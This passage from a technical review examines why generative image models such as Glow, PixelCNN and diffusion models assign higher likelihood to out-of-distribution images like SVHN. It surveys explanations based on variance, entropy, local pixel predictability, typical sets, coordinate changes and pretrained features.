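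For the constant-volume Glow the calculation needs only the variance of each colour channel, summed over pixel positions. These are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The predicted lead of SVHN is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right],$$

with $\sigma_\psi^2$ the variance of the latent Gaussian and the $\alpha$s computed from the network's weights. Squares can't be negative, so the formula never predicts a lead for CIFAR-10, whatever the weights. This would explain why neither averaging several Glows nor stopping training early helped. As a further test, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance of images by moving their pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

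They call the approximation crude, and Lu and colleagues found a case where its prediction fails. They added faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with an ordinary Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised SVHN's average pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so the comparison of variances still predicts that SVHN will receive the higher likelihood. But the noisy SVHN images received lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Lu and colleagues report the noise variance as 0.0064, but the change in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two of the 256 pixel levels.

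Total variance is evidently the wrong summary. Independent noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, which they rarely do in photographs, so even a small amount moves an image in directions where the model's density drops very steeply. The general formula with the full curvature matrix could account for this, but the version with one variance per colour channel can't.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, ran a similar test at a range of noise strengths, with Glow trained on either CIFAR-10 or CelebA. They raised the standard deviation of the noise on SVHN from 0.001 to 0.02, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The AUROC climbed steadily and was close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01.

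Their explanation returns to entropy. They prove that if $Q'$ is the OOD distribution after adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average lead of the ID images over $Q'$ is at least

$$\frac d2\log\left(e^{2H(Q)/d}+2\pi e\sigma^2\right)-H(P)-D_{KL}(P\|M).$$

The first term is a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy images, and it grows with $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.01$, about 2.6 pixel levels, the noise alone has an entropy of 3.40 bits per dimension. No model can average fewer bits per dimension than the entropy of the data, so any model must average at least 3.40 on the noisy images, close to the 3.46 that Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow averaged on clean CIFAR-10 test images. The inversion should therefore end at roughly the noise strength where Kim and Yoon observed near-perfect detection.

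Lu and colleagues' weaker noise has an entropy of only about 2.76 bits per pixel value, too little for the bound to guarantee a reversal. The bound omits the divergence of the noisy images from the model, which probably made up the shortfall. Kim and Yoon saw a sign of this divergence when they used pure noise as the OOD data. A Glow trained on CelebA and one trained on SVHN detected the noise at similar strengths, while the CIFAR models needed stronger noise. They consider CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's, so entropy alone doesn't explain the difference.

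### What coupling layers learn

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, offer a reason why unfamiliar images cost a flow so little. If $x_{\text{id}}$ is the part of the image that a coupling layer copies, the layer turns the rest into

$$y_{\text{change}}=\left(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\right)\odot\exp\left(s(x_{\text{id}})\right).$$

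Here $t$ is the shift and $s$ is the log scale. Training pushes the values of $s$ up, because their sum is the volume term. But large scales also push the output away from zero, to values where the latent Gaussian has low density. The layer can avoid this only if $x_{\text{change}}+t$ is close to zero, so $-t$ must predict the hidden pixels well. An image therefore gets high likelihood whenever the layers can predict some of its pixels from others.

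Predicting pixels usually requires no knowledge of what the image depicts. RealNVP's standard layers hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. A RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST accurately predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits, although its training data contained no digits. The log scales were largest in flat backgrounds, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black. SVHN and MNIST images have many flat areas, and a blank grey square is entirely flat.

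Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism when they hid the top or bottom half of the image instead. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected, but the second and third layers reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits under the FashionMNIST model. The second layer can do this because the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half. A network trained on clothing could not otherwise infer the top of a digit from its bottom. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and it also works for almost any image with regular structure.

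Maximum likelihood doesn't rule out densities that are very high at OOD images. Given any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, one can draw balls around the training images small enough to hold at most half of the total probability, then move all the probability outside the balls to small regions around the OOD images. The new density equals the old one at every training image, so both have the same training likelihood, but the new one can be arbitrarily high at the OOD images. Which density a flow learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

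When Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, it separated them, so flows have the capacity to do better. The type of input also mattered. They trained RealNVP on 1,792 features that EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, computes from each image. AUROCs were close to 1 for the models trained on SVHN and CelebA features, and 0.73 for the model trained on CIFAR-10 features and tested on SVHN. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so lower dimensionality is unlikely to fully explain these results. But EfficientNet learned from labelled photographs, so this detector uses information about content that an unlabelled CIFAR-10 training set doesn't provide.

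PixelCNN predicts pixels from their neighbours even more directly, and it shows the inversion despite having no coupling layers. Schirrmeister and colleagues likewise found that low-level features dominate the likelihood in convolutional networks.

### The same ranking in different models

If local predictability drives likelihood, it should also affect how images within one dataset rank by likelihood. Lu and colleagues tested this in April 2026 by ranking the CIFAR-10 test images from highest to lowest density under several kinds of network. PixelCNN++, Glow, a diffusion model and iGPT (a transformer that predicts an image's pixels in sequence) provide their own likelihoods.

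I-JEPA and DINOv2 learn image features without labels and define no density, so Lu and colleagues built a score for them from the same two parts as a flow's likelihood: a simple reference density for the features, and a volume term computed from how strongly the features respond to small changes in the image. This score need not be a true density, so they compared only rankings.

Images with smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas received the highest densities, and busy, textured images received the lowest. Lu and colleagues measured simplicity by JPEG file size and by the average difference between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the rank correlation between density and simplicity.

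| Model | Small JPEG file | Small pixel differences |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The models also correlated with each other, at 0.89 for the diffusion model and PixelCNN++, 0.75 for iGPT and either of them, and just under 0.5 for I-JEPA and either iGPT or the diffusion model. Serrà and colleagues also use the strong link with file size in a correction that combines likelihood with compressed length.

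Even a perfect density model would rank some CIFAR-10 images above others, so ranking simpler images higher isn't an error in itself. The retraining experiments are stronger evidence. Lu and colleagues trained new models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex ones. They also trained models on just the single lowest-density image, which was the same photograph for iGPT, PixelCNN++ and Glow. The table gives the rank correlation between each new model and the one trained on all of CIFAR-10. Where an entry has two values, they come from two stages of training.

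| Training data | iGPT | PixelCNN++ | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complex 10% of images | 0.80 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Single most complex image | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.89 / 0.84 |
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Models trained only on complex images still gave simple images the highest density, so the preference can't come from simple images in the training set. For iGPT and PixelCNN++, it can't come from the architecture alone either, because the untrained networks don't have it. Glow is a partial exception because it has a moderate preference for simple images before training.

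The surprising results from training on a single image fit the account based on neighbouring pixels. Even a complex photograph contains thousands of pairs of adjacent pixels, which may be enough for a model to learn that adjacent pixels are usually alike. PixelCNN++ failed the single-image test because, after training on one photograph, it ranked images by how closely their colours and textures resembled that photograph. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted.

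DINOv2 was an exception to this pattern on CIFAR-10. Its ranking was nearly uncorrelated with those of PixelCNN++, the diffusion model and iGPT (−0.07 to −0.02), and had a correlation of 0.42 with I-JEPA's. DINOv2 was trained on much larger images, so Lu and colleagues had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images before scoring them. They attribute the result to this enlargement combined with DINOv2's own biases. Enlargement alone can't be the cause, because the images were also enlarged for I-JEPA and the diffusion model. On ImageNet, at a more suitable resolution, DINOv2's ranking correlated with those of both models (0.54 to 0.57), and all three tended to rank images with smaller JPEG files higher (0.51 to 0.66). The exception therefore seems limited to small images, though nobody has isolated the reason.

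### A detector that works on noise

A working detector can't add noise only to OOD images, because identifying those images is its task. Kim and Yoon address this with a score called Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). SPEM uses ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to compute and store features of every ID training image. For a test image, it finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between the image's features and any stored ones. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is fixed at 0.4, and takes the flow's likelihood of the noisy image as the score. Images less similar to the training data receive more noise, so their likelihood falls further.

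In a variant called SPEM-noise, Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image, and set $\alpha$ to 0.1. They also tested $\lambda$ as a score without any flow. The flow in these experiments was ResFlow, which uses invertible residual networks instead of coupling layers.

| Pair | Raw likelihood | SPEM | SPEM-noise | Similarity $\lambda$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
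| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST→MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN→CelebA | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
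| MNIST→FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM performs much better than raw likelihood, but the last column shows that the improvement comes from similarity. Similarity alone matches or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. On the tenth, SVHN→CIFAR-100, SPEM leads by 0.0003. Kim and Yoon say they don't claim to surpass similarity alone.

In SPEM-noise, the only information about the test image that reaches the flow is $\lambda$, in the form of noise strength. The flow gives stronger noise lower likelihood, so it converts the similarity score into a likelihood, with some random error. It does this so reliably that the result is good evidence that likelihood tracks the amount of fine-grained randomness in an input, but not that the flow has learned anything useful about CIFAR-10 or CelebA.

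Kim and Yoon argue that the flow does contribute when similarity is less accurate. They set the noise using random numbers that gave an AUROC of about 0.76, instead of the real similarities. SPEM scored 0.816 on SVHN→CIFAR-10, 0.819 on SVHN→CIFAR-100 and 0.785 on SVHN→CelebA. But raw likelihood reaches at least 0.995 on all three pairs, so the added noise made a nearly perfect detector much worse. A test on CIFAR-10→SVHN, where raw likelihood fails, would have been more informative.

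The experiment on MNIST digits with 15 kinds of damage gives a fairer estimate of what the flow adds to real similarities. SPEM's largest gain over similarity alone was 0.009, for changes in brightness, and its largest loss was 0.020, for changes of scale. Both methods scored only about 0.62 on rotated digits.

### Why tables rarely show the inversion

If simplicity is the cause, the inversion could also occur outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, looked for it in 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. They trained NICE, an early flow with a constant volume term, on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and the anomalies.

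The AUROC of raw likelihood fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 0.465. It fell below 0.6 on five. Its average was 0.858, while the best of 13 other anomaly detectors averaged 0.836. Each method used the settings that gave it the best average on these same datasets, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

Kim and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of the inversion, meant to distinguish a faulty model from a hard dataset. Most other detectors must beat the flow, and the smallest of their winning margins must exceed a threshold. No dataset met this definition, including yeast, where eight of the 13 other detectors also had AUROCs below 0.5. But no dataset could have met it at the main thresholds, which ran from 0.3 to 0.6, because no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset. No dataset met it at much smaller thresholds either, but a single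 detector that beats the flow only slightly is enough to keep a dataset from meeting the definition. The count of AUROCs below 0.5 is more useful evidence.

One proposed explanation for why likelihood works better on tables than on images is that tables have fewer dimensions. OOD data receive a higher average log-likelihood when their entropy is lower than that of the training data by more than their divergence from the training distribution. If each dimension contributes equally, this gap in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The spread of log-likelihoods usually grows more slowly, so the two sets of values overlap less as dimensions are added. In the earlier Gaussian example, reducing the dimensions from 3,072 to two raises the AUROC only from practically zero to 0.2, so the OOD data still usually receive the higher likelihood.

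Their experiment with images gave a similar result. They used independent component analysis to re-express the images as nearly independent components, then trained RealNVP on either 1,024 or 30 of them.

| Pair | 1,024 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA→SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |
| SVHN→CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |
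| SVHN→CelebA | 0.998 | 0.948 |

Reducing the number of dimensions moved every AUROC towards 0.5, but no inverted pair rose above 0.5. Low dimensionality can make an inversion less severe, but it doesn't explain AUROCs well above 0.5. Where AUROCs are that high, the anomalies must lack the combination of low entropy and small divergence that SVHN has under a CIFAR-10 model.

The other explanation is that columns in a table, such as age and blood pressure, are usually less closely related than adjacent pixels, so a flow has fewer general-purpose predictions to learn. Kim and colleagues measured this by estimating how many dimensions the data occupy and dividing by the number of columns or pixel values. The ratio was at most 0.02 for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, compared with 0.39 to 0.81 for four tabular examples. Image features from a trained network fall in between. CIFAR-10 features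 occupied about 23 of 512 dimensions, a ratio of 0.04, and raw likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the anomaly-detection task built from them.

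## Whether density is the wrong quantity or the model is a poor fit

Researchers agree that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high likelihood to images of house numbers, but they disagree about whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would do the same. If it would, better training cannot make raw likelihood a reliable way to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Otherwise, the problem is the models or the decision to fit them to pixels.

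### The typical-set argument

In a high-dimensional distribution, the point of highest density can be one that samples almost never come near. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin. The density falls with distance $r$ from the origin in proportion to $e^{-r^2/2}$, but the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows in proportion to $r^{3071}$. Their product determines how likely a sample is to fall at distance $r$. It is largest at about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$, and about 99.7% of samples lie between 53.3 and 57.5 from the origin.

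The average sample has a log-density 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats below the origin's. The standard deviation across samples is only about 39 nats, so the origin's log-density is 39 standard deviations above the average. A detector that accepts every input above a density threshold would accept the origin.

Information theory calls the region where samples do fall the typical set. In the definition that Le Lan and Dinh use, a sequence of $N$ independent draws from $p$ is typical if

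$$\left|H(p)+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log p(x_n)\right|\le\epsilon,$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy. As $N$ grows, the probability that a sequence is typical approaches 1. An OOD detector sees one image at a time, so $N=1$, and the condition is simply that the image's log-density is close to the average. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, as *SCOPED* (2025) points out, the log-density equals the average exactly on the shell of radius $\sqrt d$. The Gaussian's log-densities bunch tightly because its coordinates are themselves thousands of independent draws. Pixels are not independent, so the theorem promises nothing comparable for photographs.

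The typicality argument explains the SVHN result only if house numbers have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 but occupy so little volume that none appeared among its 60,000 images. If so, a detector should test whether an image's density is typical, not whether it is high. Duarte and colleagues still gave typicality as a reason for the inversion in 2025.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. Their sampler steers a partly denoised image towards the densest clean image it could become, whereas an ordinary sampler picks one at random. It produced blank images when started from heavy noise, cartoon-like drawings from moderate noise, and blurry photographs from light noise. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling practically never produces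 such images.

So trained image models do contain regions like the Gaussian's origin. But these densities are the models' estimates, and if a model trained without any cartoons assigns high density to them, that could just as well be a mistake.

### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the premise about SVHN because it requires house numbers to lie in the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution (the set of images with positive density). The process that produced CIFAR-10 would then eventually produce a house number if it ran for long enough. They find it more reasonable to assume that the two supports don't overlap, though they admit that nobody can test this. On their assumption, raw likelihood under a perfect model would separate the two datasets perfectly.

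They also argue that overlapping supports would have implausible consequences, one being that no detector could be perfect. Perfect detection would indeed be impossible, but this is weak evidence against overlap because the unavoidable error can be tiny. The two Gaussians in the earlier entropy example overlap everywhere, yet their samples lie about 55 and 28 from the origin, so a distance threshold halfway between would practically never misclassify a sample.

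It also follows that a wrong model can detect data from a particular OOD source better than the true density does. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score is the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ of the ID and OOD densities, so a model proportional to this ratio beats a perfect model of $p$. Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and training a second Glow briefly on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the first, but its AUROC on CelebA was higher, at 0.98 against 0.96.

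Their objection to the typical set itself is harder to answer. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads. It is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any one sequence with exactly 75 heads, yet the typical set leaves it out. Replacing one of the typical sequences with 100 heads would give a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. A small set that holds nearly all the probability can therefore include 100 heads or exclude it.

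Most people would still suspect a coin that gave 100 heads, because a two-headed coin would do so every time, while no equally simple mechanism produces one particular mixed sequence. That reasoning compares two possible sources, so it requires more than the first coin's distribution.

If the true density at house numbers is zero, the models must be wrong there, but the error can be small enough that they almost never generate a house number. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small example. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to each of a million images, there are 10,000 OOD images, and a model mistakenly assigns 1% of the probability to the OOD images. Each OOD image then has probability $10^{-6}$ and each ID image has $0.99\times10^{-6}$, so every OOD image is more likely under the model than every ID image. Yet the average log-likelihood of ID images has fallen by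 only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the images the model generates are still ID. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough.

The error in a real model may be far smaller. An SVHN image takes about 1,020 more bits to encode under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 than under one trained on SVHN, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 model gives all SVHN-like images together a probability of roughly $2^{-1020}$. The model would never generate one, and moving that probability back to CIFAR-10 would not measurably change its likelihood on any test set, so a modeller could not detect the mistake from test likelihood or sample quality.

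Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence with PixelCNN++, which they trained on FashionMNIST in two ways, with five random seeds each. Ordinary maximum likelihood gave an average log-likelihood of −1,550 on held-out clothing and an AUROC of 0.097 against MNIST. When they also trained the model to lower the likelihood of MNIST digits, the average became −1,562 and the AUROC 1.000. Two models can therefore fit clothing about equally well but rank digits against clothing in nearly opposite order. This doesn't establish the true density at a digit, and the second model had seen digits in training, whereas a detector in use can't be assumed to have trained on the outliers it meets.

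In both accounts, the trained model assigns house numbers high density but negligible total probability. The accounts differ on whether the true distribution does the same. A typicality test could work in either case, because mistakenly high likelihoods are also unusual, so its success can't show which account is right. For SVHN, estimation error seems the better explanation, because the alternative implies that collecting enough CIFAR-10 images would eventually produce a house number, even though the dataset's classes are all animals and vehicles.

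### What a detector can guarantee without assumptions

Zhang and colleagues also prove that any score that doesn't identify each image uniquely does no better than chance on some OOD distributions, even if it uses the true ID density. A score is a single number, and many images share the same one. Shifting probability between images with equal scores creates a new distribution of images with exactly the same distribution of scores.

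Their example uses a standard two-dimensional Gaussian. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate for every point in the upper-left or lower-right quadrant leaves all points in the other two quadrants. The resulting distribution is very different, but each point stays the same distance from the origin, so the log-densities are distributed as before and the AUROC is 0.5. A typicality score also fails because it depends only on the log-density.

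The theorem implies that each detector fails on some OOD data, but not necessarily on all of it or on SVHN in particular. One score therefore can't be called better than another in general, only on specified OOD data.

### A change of coordinates reorders densities

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model can't guarantee detection, whatever the number of dimensions. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's result should not depend on how the data is represented. For example, saving a photograph in a different format without losing information doesn't make it more or less anomalous. But densities change whenever a transformation stretches some regions more than others, so a detector that relies on density alone violates this principle.

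Take the density $p(x)=2x$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The point $x=0.9$ has density 1.8 and $x=0.1$ has density 0.2, so 0.9 counts as more normal. Now record $y=x^4$ instead, which loses no information. The change-of-variables formula divides the density by the derivative $4x^3$:

$$p_Y(x^4)=\frac{2x}{4x^3}=\frac{1}{2x^2}.$$

The first point now has density 0.62 and the second has 50. A detector that accepts the densest 95% of the distribution rejects $x$ below 0.224 in the original coordinate and $x$ above 0.975 in the new one. With $y=x^2$ the density is 1 everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor the typical set can distinguish any point from the others.

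The same can be done in any number of dimensions. Let $s$ be any continuous score that never falls below some positive number. Le Lan and Dinh leave every coordinate unchanged except the last, $x_D$, which they replace by

$$\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The density in the new coordinates is exactly $s$. Even fixing the overall distribution doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions an invertible map can swap the densities of any two chosen points and leave the distribution unchanged. So if we know only that a flow maps images to a standard Gaussian, we can't infer which images land near its centre.

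They also built an example in ordinary pixel values. Nearly all of its 15,625 pixels are close to black, spread over a cube of colours ten levels wide, and about one in a thousand is white, within a cube one level wide. (The white share printed in the paper, $1001^{-3}$, must be a slip for 1/1001, which gives the densities it reports.) The white pixels stand out to any viewer. But the black pixels, though about a thousand times as common, are spread over a thousand times the volume, so both have the same density. Even a perfect density-based detector therefore flags only a handful of pixels in one dark shade of grey.

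Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero under any invertible map, so no change of coordinates can give an image outside the support a higher density than the in-distribution images. Le Lan and Dinh assume positive density everywhere, and defend this by noting that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 makes every image possible in principle.

This is possible, but not necessarily likely. With added noise that has a standard deviation of one pixel level, a house number that differs from every possible CIFAR-10 image by ten levels in each pixel value would have a negative log-density above 150,000 nats. The average CIFAR-10 test image has about 7,400 under Glow. If the datasets are that far apart, adding noise removes the zero densities and keeps the correct order.

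### Whether some coordinates are better than others

Le Lan and Dinh argue that anyone who uses density should justify the representation. They accept that people rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector, but they point out that pixel values, while they record something physical, also depend on human choices. Manufacturers tuned film and sensors to a reference photograph known as the Shirley card, and the makers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN shrank their images. Standard image files also store light intensity after a curve close to a power of 1/2.2, which is the same kind of transformation as $y=x^4$ but milder.

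*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) builds on Bishop's original analysis to prove that ranking by low ID density gives the highest possible AUROC if the OOD data are uniform in the chosen space. The best score is the ratio of OOD to ID density, $q(x)/p(x)$, and when $q$ is constant, only $p$ affects the ranking. Choosing coordinates therefore amounts to guessing where OOD data will fall. For example, data that are uniform in $y=x^4$ concentrate near $x=1$, where their density in $x$ is $4x^3$, so rejecting $x$ above 0.975 is the right response to them.

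OOD data distributed uniformly in pixel space are random noise, which raw likelihood does detect. Images of house numbers do not resemble noise, so the theorem gives no reason to expect pixel density to detect them. Likelihood ratios divide by a second density, which removes the dependence on coordinates but requires an explicit guess about the OOD data.

Some quantities derived from likelihood avoid the problem as well. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) proves that the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a model's parameters is the same in every representation. The stretching factor depends on the image and not on the parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. This may explain how maximum likelihood can train an excellent image generator even though the likelihood of a single image means little. The result covers one model written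 in two coordinate systems, so a network trained afresh on transformed images may still learn something different.

### Likelihood on pretrained features

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, claim that likelihood fails because it is computed in pixel space, not because it is inherently flawed. They pass each image through a fixed, pretrained encoder, a network that turns images into a few hundred or a few thousand features. They then train a diffusion model on the features of ID images only, and use its differential equation to compute the log-likelihood of a new image's features. Their diffusion model gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 when trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, but ranked the two correctly when trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier.

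Their main experiment used ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 classes) as the ID data. The OOD data came from four collections: OpenImage-O (varied photographs), Textures, iNaturalist (plant and animal species) and ImageNet-O, which they class as near-OOD. They compared likelihood with two other scores that need no labels. KNN is the distance to the nearest ID features, and Residual measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions in which ID features vary. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four collections.

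| Encoder | How it was trained | Likelihood | KNN | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Labels, ImageNet-21K | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| DINOv2 | No labels, 142 million images | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| Swin | Labels, ImageNet-21K | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| DINO | No labels, ImageNet-1K | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| ResNet50d | Labels, ImageNet-21K | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| DeiT | Labels, ImageNet-21K | 0.829 | 0.855 | 0.842 |
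| RepVGG | Labels, ImageNet-21K | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| BiT | Labels, ImageNet-21K | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.841 |
| MAE | No labels, ImageNet-1K | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |

Likelihood ranks first with ViT and, by less than 0.001, with DINOv2, but last with the other seven encoders. Ding and colleagues acknowledge its weakness on the convolutional networks (ResNet50d, RepVGG and BiT) and suggest that these networks may need a larger diffusion model because they produce 2,048 or more features. They also tried a version that uses class labels. With ViT it reached 0.964, barely above the 0.960 of the far simpler Mahalanobis score, which fits little more than a Gaussian to each class.

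Most of the variation comes from the encoder. The AUROC of likelihood varies by 0.31 across encoders, while changing the score for a given encoder changes the result by at most 0.07. MAE and DINO share an architecture, a training set and a feature size of 768, but MAE learned by reconstructing hidden patches of images, and DINO by producing matching features for different crops of the same image. This difference in training alone raises the AUROC from 0.638 with MAE to 0.872 with DINO.

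The inversion returns with MAE features. On iNaturalist, likelihood scored 0.414, and KNN and Residual also fell below chance, at 0.480 and 0.425. Because three such different scores failed together, the features are the most likely cause. MAE's task of filling in missing pixels resembles what flows and PixelCNN do, which may be why its features share their weakness.

Part of the success may also come from knowledge outside the ID data. ImageNet-21K has many more categories than ImageNet-1K, so an encoder trained on its labels may already distinguish some of the objects meant to be unfamiliar. DINO is a fairer test because it learned from the ID collection without labels. Its score of 0.872 is the best support in these results for the claim that likelihood works outside pixel space, although Residual did better on the same features.

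The density model still matters. Järve and colleagues ran an independent test with ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC followed by the far-OOD AUROC.

| ID dataset | Diffusion likelihood | Single Gaussian | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.906 / 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.802 / 0.824 |
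| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 / 0.638 | 0.709 / 0.772 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10→SVHN, diffusion likelihood in feature space scored 0.933, compared with the 0.105 that Bomatter and colleagues measured on pixels. On ImageNet-200, it was close to chance for near-OOD data and did worse than a single Gaussian with no correlations between features. KNN did well on the same features, so they contained the necessary information, and the diffusion model's failure to use it is another case of estimation error. Järve and colleagues suspect their model was too small or badly tuned for 200 classes.

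Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models on DINOv2 features, varying model size, learning rate and training time. They found a matching pattern, in which the models that fitted ID features better also detected OOD images better. They contrast this with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a better-fitting model can detect worse. That finding depends on overlapping supports, so the two results are compatible.

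Even with a good encoder, one still has to guess what OOD data will look like. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the geometry of an encoder's features determines whether it is sensitive to changes in content or appearance. The paper combines several encoders because the kind of change isn't known in advance.

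### Evidence that would separate the explanations

No experiment on CIFAR-10 can reveal its true density at an image of a house number, but researchers could use an artificial source whose density is known. Suppose a program draws textured shapes and never draws plain ones. If a model trained on its output gives plain shapes higher likelihood, the cause is estimation error, and researchers could check whether more data or larger models reduce it. A second program could draw plain shapes at a known, tiny rate. Its exact density would show whether a perfect model would also give plain shapes higher likelihood, as the typical-set argument implies.

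Applying a known change of coordinates to the data would separate the effect of representation from that of poor fit. One could train one model on ordinary images and another on the same images with a fixed brightness curve applied, then use the change-of-variables formula to convert the second model's densities back. Two perfect models would agree on every image, so any disagreement would be estimation error. Just and Ghosal ran a simple version of this test when they rotated FashionMNIST, which changed the AUROCs of all three flows.

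A test of pretrained features has to vary the encoder and the score separately, and the encoder should be trained only on the ID images. Training an encoder on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and testing it on SVHN would meet both conditions. If likelihood and KNN both succeed, the features explain most of the success. If KNN succeeds and likelihood fails, as on ImageNet-200, the features are adequate and the density model causes the failure.

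## Correcting the likelihood with a second quantity

The best possible test for OOD inputs thresholds the ratio of the ID density $p(x)$ to the OOD density $q(x)$. Using raw likelihood alone in effect assumes a uniform $q$. Since $q$ is unknown in practice, researchers have replaced it with other quantities, such as the likelihood under a second model or the compressed size of the input. Each substitute implies an assumption about the OOD data.

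The two Gaussians from the entropy example show how much the assumption matters. The ID data follow $N(0,I)$ in 3,072 dimensions, the OOD data follow $N(0,0.25I)$, and raw likelihood ranks them in the wrong order. If $r$ is the distance from the centre, dividing by the true OOD density gives

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\approx 1.5\,r^2-2{,}129.$$

This log-ratio averages 2,479 nats for ID points and −977 for OOD points, which separates them almost perfectly. If the designer had instead guessed that OOD data follow the wider $N(0,4I)$, the log-ratio would be $2{,}129-0.375\,r^2$. It would average 977 for ID points and 1,841 for OOD points, so OOD points would still score higher. The first ratio fails on points that do come from $N(0,4I)$. They average about 16,300 under it, so the detector would accept them, although raw likelihood rejects them easily.

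A model that assigns probability $p(x)$ to an image can encode it in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so the log-ratio is also how many fewer bits the trained model needs than the second one. Detection works if this difference is larger on ID images than on OOD images.
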